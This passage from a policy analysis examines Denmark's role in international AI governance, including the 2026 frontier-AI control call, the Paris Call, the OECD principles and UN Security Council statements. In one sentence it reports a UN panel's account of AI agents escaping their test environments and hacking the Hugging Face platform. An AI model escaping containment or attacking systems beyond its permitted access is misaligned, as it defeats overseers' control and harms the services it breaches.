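- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

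This goes well beyond the dialogue and cooperation that the ministry had aimed for in 2024. It also takes up the question of thresholds, which was left unanswered in Paris. The wording is still loose in places. The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing but do not say what law would require it, and the phrase "explore creating" does not commit anyone to creating an institution.

Frederiksen's signature is stronger evidence of Danish policy than the one in Paris, because fewer governments signed. The first list had leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on it, so Denmark was not just following the rest of the EU. It does not seem to have led the effort either. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list and the others follow roughly in alphabetical order, which suggests that Denmark joined an initiative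 by its Nordic neighbours. Frederiksen also signed a shared text, which takes less commitment than making the case in her own words.

A more serious limitation is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Most of the companies that build frontier models are based in the United States and China, so the signatories were largely asking for control over an industry based elsewhere. Support did grow, and by 2 November about 30 countries had signed what appears to be the same call, according to the Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

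### The Paris Call of November 2026

Seven weeks after the September call, President Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers to agree on another text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Denmark was not among the six governments that signed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Denmark was still not included, and the EU was on neither list.

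The signatories promised to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive findings, and to warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The Paris Call is weaker on outside testing than the September call, which Frederiksen had signed. Signatories of the September call wanted testing to be mandatory, whereas the developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

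Unlike the September call, the Paris Call was signed by companies that build AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it, but Google and Meta did not. Of the texts discussed here, it comes closest to the multi-stakeholder model that Denmark favours, so Denmark's absence is rather surprising.

Disagreement is an unlikely reason for Denmark's absence. The Paris Call refers with approval to the September call, and Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both. About 50 people took part in the discussions, so Denmark may not have been invited, or the government may have needed longer to decide. The lists were also still changing, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was on the Canadian list but not on the Dutch one a day later. The organisers kept the declaration open to new endorsements, so Denmark could have joined after 10 November.

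### The network of AI safety institutes

Signatories to the Paris Call wanted the international network of AI safety institutes to help make test methods and results easier to compare, and available to countries in more regions. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them better. Governments agreed on the idea of a network in Seoul and launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without the word "safety".

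Denmark was not one of the founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not appear to have joined since, so it takes part only through the EU. France has its own seat alongside the EU's, so EU countries can also be members individually, and Kenya's membership shows that a country does not need a large AI industry to belong.

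Denmark probably loses little in practice as long as the EU passes on what it learns. But a country with its own institute can examine a model itself and bring the results to a negotiation. The single specialist mentioned in the 2024 strategy, if the ministry ever hired one, would be a very limited substitute for an institute.

Some of the work may now happen among the Nordic and Baltic countries, whose digital ministers meet as a group in which Denmark is a full member and does not need an invitation. At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 2026, Norway announced that the safety of frontier AI would be its main focus when it chairs their cooperation in 2027. The ministers also adopted a joint statement on relying too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported.

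## Working on AI rules at the OECD and the United Nations

The OECD and the United Nations work on AI all year round. In its 2024 strategy, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained how it hoped to influence this work. Danish diplomats and the other ministries concerned first try to get the EU's 27 members to agree on a common position, which the EU then argues for at the OECD or the United Nations. The ministry expected to have most influence through "strong and well-coordinated EU participation".

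Denmark wants the common position to protect the multi-stakeholder model, which the ministry considers the best way to keep the internet open to everyone and to stop arbitrary shutdowns. Denmark also wants stronger language on human rights online. It pursues this in the UN Human Rights Council, in the Freedom Online Coalition (a group of governments that defend internet freedom) and through the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content.

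The ministry does not resolve a difficulty in the multi-stakeholder model. It wants to "govern together" with industry and civil society, but it also holds that setting the rules is a political responsibility. A company that helps to write a rule has a chance to weaken it. Setting the rules could remain a political responsibility if companies only gave advice, but that would be consultation rather than governing together.

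The main argument for going through the EU is its size. It has about 450 million people, and foreign companies have to obey its laws if they want to sell there. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark had already acted on this reasoning when it moved the tech ambassador from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen. Its announcement, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, lists closer work with EU members and in multilateral forums among the reasons for the move. The announcement mentions 1 August without a year, but the year was almost certainly 2023, because the ministry was then preparing the 2024 strategy.

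The drawback, as with the EU's approval of the Paris summit statement, is that Denmark's own view is hard to see. Outsiders can't tell which sentences of the final text Denmark asked for or what it gave up to get them, so even those who agree with the method find it hard to judge whether it works.

### The OECD

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are not legally binding. Half of them call for AI systems that benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, are open enough for people to understand and challenge their results, work safely, and have someone accountable for them.

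The other half ask governments to do five things:

- invest in AI research and development
- build up the data, computing power and other resources that AI depends on
- make rules that allow new systems to be tested and that fit with other countries' rules
- prepare workers for changes in their jobs
- cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI

In the 2024 revision, governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. They also gave more attention to false information and the environment.

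Denmark supports the principles as an OECD member. The organisation normally decides by consensus, so Denmark must have accepted the text, but this does not show that it proposed any of it. Wording agreed at the OECD can become law in Denmark, because the EU based the definition of an AI system in its AI Act largely on the OECD's.

Denmark belongs to the Global Partnership on AI and appears to belong to the group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process, but it started neither. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership, which brings governments and experts together on practical projects. It joined forces with the OECD in 2024, and all OECD members now belong to it. The G7, which does not include Denmark, began the Hiroshima process and in 2023 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan set up the wider group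 of supporting countries in 2024.

Denmark belongs to the OECD and has taken part in its discussions. The OECD's speaker biography, *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*, describes the tech ambassador as representing the government "in global governance forums on emerging technologies". This is evidence that she spoke at an OECD event, but it does not show what she argued for or whether anyone took it up.

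### The General Assembly

Denmark is easier to follow at the United Nations, where governments put their names to draft resolutions. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian uses of AI and, in December, a third on military uses. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The catalogue entry for the draft, the United Nations' *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, lists Denmark as one of 55 sponsors. A week before adoption, Denmark also joined a statement of support, which the EU's diplomatic service published as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024).

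EU countries sponsor General Assembly drafts individually, because the EU is only an observer there. Sponsorship tells us rather little about Denmark, though, because 19 of the 27 EU members were among the 55 sponsors and at least six of the other eight joined the statement. More than 120 countries backed the resolution by the time the Assembly adopted it on 21 March, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

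China led the second resolution, which is about helping poorer countries build the skills and means to use AI. Neither Denmark nor any other EU member was among the 28 sponsors listed in the United Nations' *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The list later grew to more than 140 countries, and the United States supported the text, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Denmark may have joined then, but this is unconfirmed.

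The General Assembly adopted both the American and the Chinese texts without a vote, so Denmark has no recorded vote on either. It adopted the Chinese text on 1 July, according to the United Nations' entry for the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). No country insisted on a vote, so Denmark did not object to either text strongly enough to demand one.

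In September 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for the internet and new technology that is part of the broader Pact for the Future. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs had wanted the compact to uphold human rights, keep the multi-stakeholder approach and narrow the gap between people with and without access to technology. It planned to pursue these aims mainly through the EU. All three are in the final compact, but many other governments wanted them too, so this does not prove that Denmark had any particular influence.

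Denmark had different national priorities at that summit. In *Summit of the Future Interactive Dialogue on Peace and Security* (2024), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the pact and put reform of UN peace operations first among three priorities. This was a natural choice because Denmark was about to join the Security Council.

The compact also led to two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it. Denmark took part in the consultations as one of the five Nordic countries. Sweden's ambassador for cyber and digital affairs welcomed the start of the talks on behalf of all five on 19 February 2025 (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the General Assembly created both bodies that August.

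The panel soon produced useful work. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it described in September 2026 how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Denmark supported the panel, as did most countries.

### Statements on the Security Council

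Denmark held one of the Security Council's ten elected seats in 2025 and 2026. The seat gave it a chance to speak under its own name, which it lacks in the EU's common positions. It still made most of its known statements on AI jointly with other countries.

| Date | Occasion | Who led or delivered it | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Informal Council meeting | Denmark | Eight Nordic and Baltic countries |
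| 19 December 2024 | Council briefing | Probably Latvia | Eight Nordic and Baltic countries |
| 19 February 2025 | Talks on the UN panel and dialogue | Sweden | Five Nordic countries |
| 4 April 2025 | Informal Council meeting | Latvia | Eight Nordic and Baltic countries |
| 24 September 2025 | Council debate | Denmark | Denmark alone |
| 25 September 2025 | Same debate, second day | Iceland | Five Nordic countries |
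| 31 December 2025 | Joint written statement | Slovenia | Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece |

The first statement dates from before Denmark joined the Council. In the *Joint Nordic-Baltic statement at UNSC Arria-formula meeting on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, the Danish speaker asked the Council to keep inviting experts from companies, civil society and universities. The speaker also called for social media platforms to be accountable for how they moderate content, and suggested that global rules could draw on the EU's AI Act. The approach is mostly the same as in the 2024 strategy, except that Denmark worked through a regional group instead of the EU.

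Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two later statements on behalf of the same eight countries. *Statement at the UNSC Briefing* (2024) came less than two weeks before Denmark took its seat on the Security Council. Denmark was a member by the time of *Arria Formula Meeting of the Security Council* (2025), but still let Latvia speak for it. A joint statement saves work and carries more countries' names, but Denmark loses a chance to be heard separately.

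The best evidence of Denmark's own view is its speech in a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, which South Korea's president chaired, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*, the Danish representative said that Denmark's main priority was safe and trustworthy AI, used in line with international law. She said this applied to weapons too, and that "responsibility and accountability cannot be delegated to machines". She supported a "cohesive global framework" for governing AI.

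Her most practical suggestions concerned UN peacekeeping. An AI system could process data from satellites, drones and sensors in real time, track troops and artillery, and send an automatic alert. A person would still make the decision, but UN staff could respond to a possible ceasefire breach faster than if they had to wait for a written report.

Denmark spoke directly after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI governance. The Danish representative did not respond to him, but she called for a global framework, which put Denmark at odds with the United States. A "framework" could mean anything from shared principles to a treaty, so the two countries may disagree less than it seems.

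Iceland's foreign minister spoke for the Nordic countries the next day. Her speech, published as the Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN's *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025), went further than the Danish one in some ways. She wanted the Council to support efforts to regulate the development and use of AI, and said it must be possible to hold states, companies and individuals liable for military systems. Denmark agreed to this wording, so it is Danish policy too, but only the Danish speech indicates what Denmark would press for on its own.

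Both speeches call for human control of weapons, but neither asks for a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the debate by repeating his call for a binding agreement by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Danish representative instead mentioned that Denmark had endorsed the non-binding Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The General Assembly has voted on resolutions about such weapons since 2023, and Denmark appears to have voted for those of 2023 and 2024, as most countries did. Those resolutions asked for a report and further talks, so voting for them did not commit Denmark to a ban.

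### The EU presidency and the final year on the Council

Denmark also held the EU's rotating presidency in the second half of 2025, but it did not speak for the EU in the September debate. The EU's own diplomats usually speak for it at the UN. The country with the presidency chairs many of the meetings in Brussels where ministers and officials negotiate, so Denmark may have had some influence over European positions that was not very visible at the UN.

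The ministry's plans for the presidency were chiefly about industry, and its 2024 strategy promised to give special priority to European innovation and economic security. The ministry also used the presidency for some diplomacy on AI and human rights. ASEF's *Human Rights & AI in Focus* (2025) reports that the ministry and the University of Copenhagen hosted a seminar for Asian and European countries in Copenhagen from 29 to 31 October.

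On the last day of the presidency, Denmark joined France and Greece in a statement on AI and international security initiated by Slovenia. The four countries were the only EU members on the Security Council at the time, so the statement was close to an EU position, though not formally one. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that they recognised the Council's responsibility for peace and said AI must comply with international law, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Washington think tank sees some use in this caution, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. The statement makes very few demands, but it keeps the subject open.

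In August 2026 Denmark held the presidency of the UN Security Council, which rotates monthly among members and lets the holder choose some of the subjects. Foreign Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen went to New York to lead meetings on 24 and 25 August. The main theme was conflict and hunger, and he also planned to speak about Ukraine and Sudan, according to B.T.'s *Løkke leder møde i FN's Sikkerhedsråd med fokus på konflikt og sult* (2026). AI was not the reason for his trip, though Denmark may have raised it at other meetings that month.

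France took over the presidency in September and held a ministerial meeting on AI on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should address these risks because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Kratsios warned again that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Denmark had a seat at the meeting, but its contribution is unconfirmed. Its prime minister had signed the call for control of frontier models two days before the meeting.

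By then it was also harder for a small country to stand out. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

### What the coalition figures count

The ministry describes its influence more confidently in coalitions that Denmark started. The largest is Tech for Democracy, which it launched in 2021 before the United States hosted the first Summit for Democracy. More than 200 partners from governments, companies and civil society took part. They produced the Copenhagen Pledge, a set of shared commitments on technology and democracy, and more than ten "action coalitions" on subjects such as reliable information during elections and harassment of women online.

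The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still displays the figure of 200, labelled "Democracy initiative partners", on its 2026 page about the office, without defining a partner or giving the number still active. A government that ran a coalition for two years and an organisation that only lent its name could each count as one. The figure counts participants and doesn't show whether any company changed a product or policy because of the pledge.

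The Danish government followed up on the pledge by setting aside 300 million kroner, roughly $44 million, for a Digital Democracy Initiative from 2023 to 2026. The initiative supports civil society groups in developing countries and crisis regions, for example by protecting climate activists and helping organisations to use AI. The sum is the amount allocated and does not measure what the projects achieved. The initiative also relied on Danish aid for the follow-up, although the conduct of the technology companies that joined the pledge would have been a harder test of it.

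The second figure is the support of all 27 EU members for Denmark's vision of EU digital diplomacy. It refers to conclusions that the member states' ministers adopted in July 2022, with further conclusions in 2023. The ministers agreed to treat digital technology as a regular part of EU foreign policy and to open an EU office in San Francisco. Foreign policy conclusions of this kind need unanimity, so the figure shows that the proposal succeeded, but not that it was unusually popular or that Denmark wrote it.

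This claim has the clearer result of the two, because the EU did open the San Francisco office. It is believable that Denmark led the effort, since it already had staff in the area and experience to share. But the evidence that it led comes from the ministry itself, and the other 26 governments might give a different account.

### An academic view from Kaliningrad

*Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), an article in the journal *Baltic Region*, makes a more general case for Danish influence. It argues that Denmark lacks military power and uses its digital success at home to gain influence abroad. It considers the tech ambassador well suited to a small state because one person with a global mandate costs less than specialist staff in many embassies.

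The evidence is mainly strategy papers and international rankings. In 2024 the UN ranked Denmark's digital public sector first in the world for the fourth time in a row, and in 2023 the OECD ranked its digital government second, after South Korea. The article also compares Denmark with Sweden, whose cyber and digital ambassador works within the foreign ministry's security department and has no offices abroad. It concludes that the Danish post has wider powers and more resources.

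This supports the claim that Denmark is good at digital government and has invested more than Sweden in tech diplomacy, but it does not show that either has changed an international rule. The article contains almost nothing about negotiations at the OECD or the UN. It credits Denmark with a "visionary proposal" that the EU later turned into law, but does not explain how the proposal led to the law. It also misnames the ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, as Mette Mølgaard.

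Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University, a Russian state university in Kaliningrad, publishes the journal. The article is mostly admiring of Denmark, even though Denmark supplies weapons to Ukraine for its war with Russia. Its main weakness is that it treats Danish plans as evidence of Danish influence. It is more critical about skilled workers. Some 2,400 IT specialists moved to Denmark in 2023 and more than 1,850 left, a net gain of about 550, down from 1,200 the year before. If the decline continues, Denmark could lose some of the digital lead on which the article bases its whole argument.
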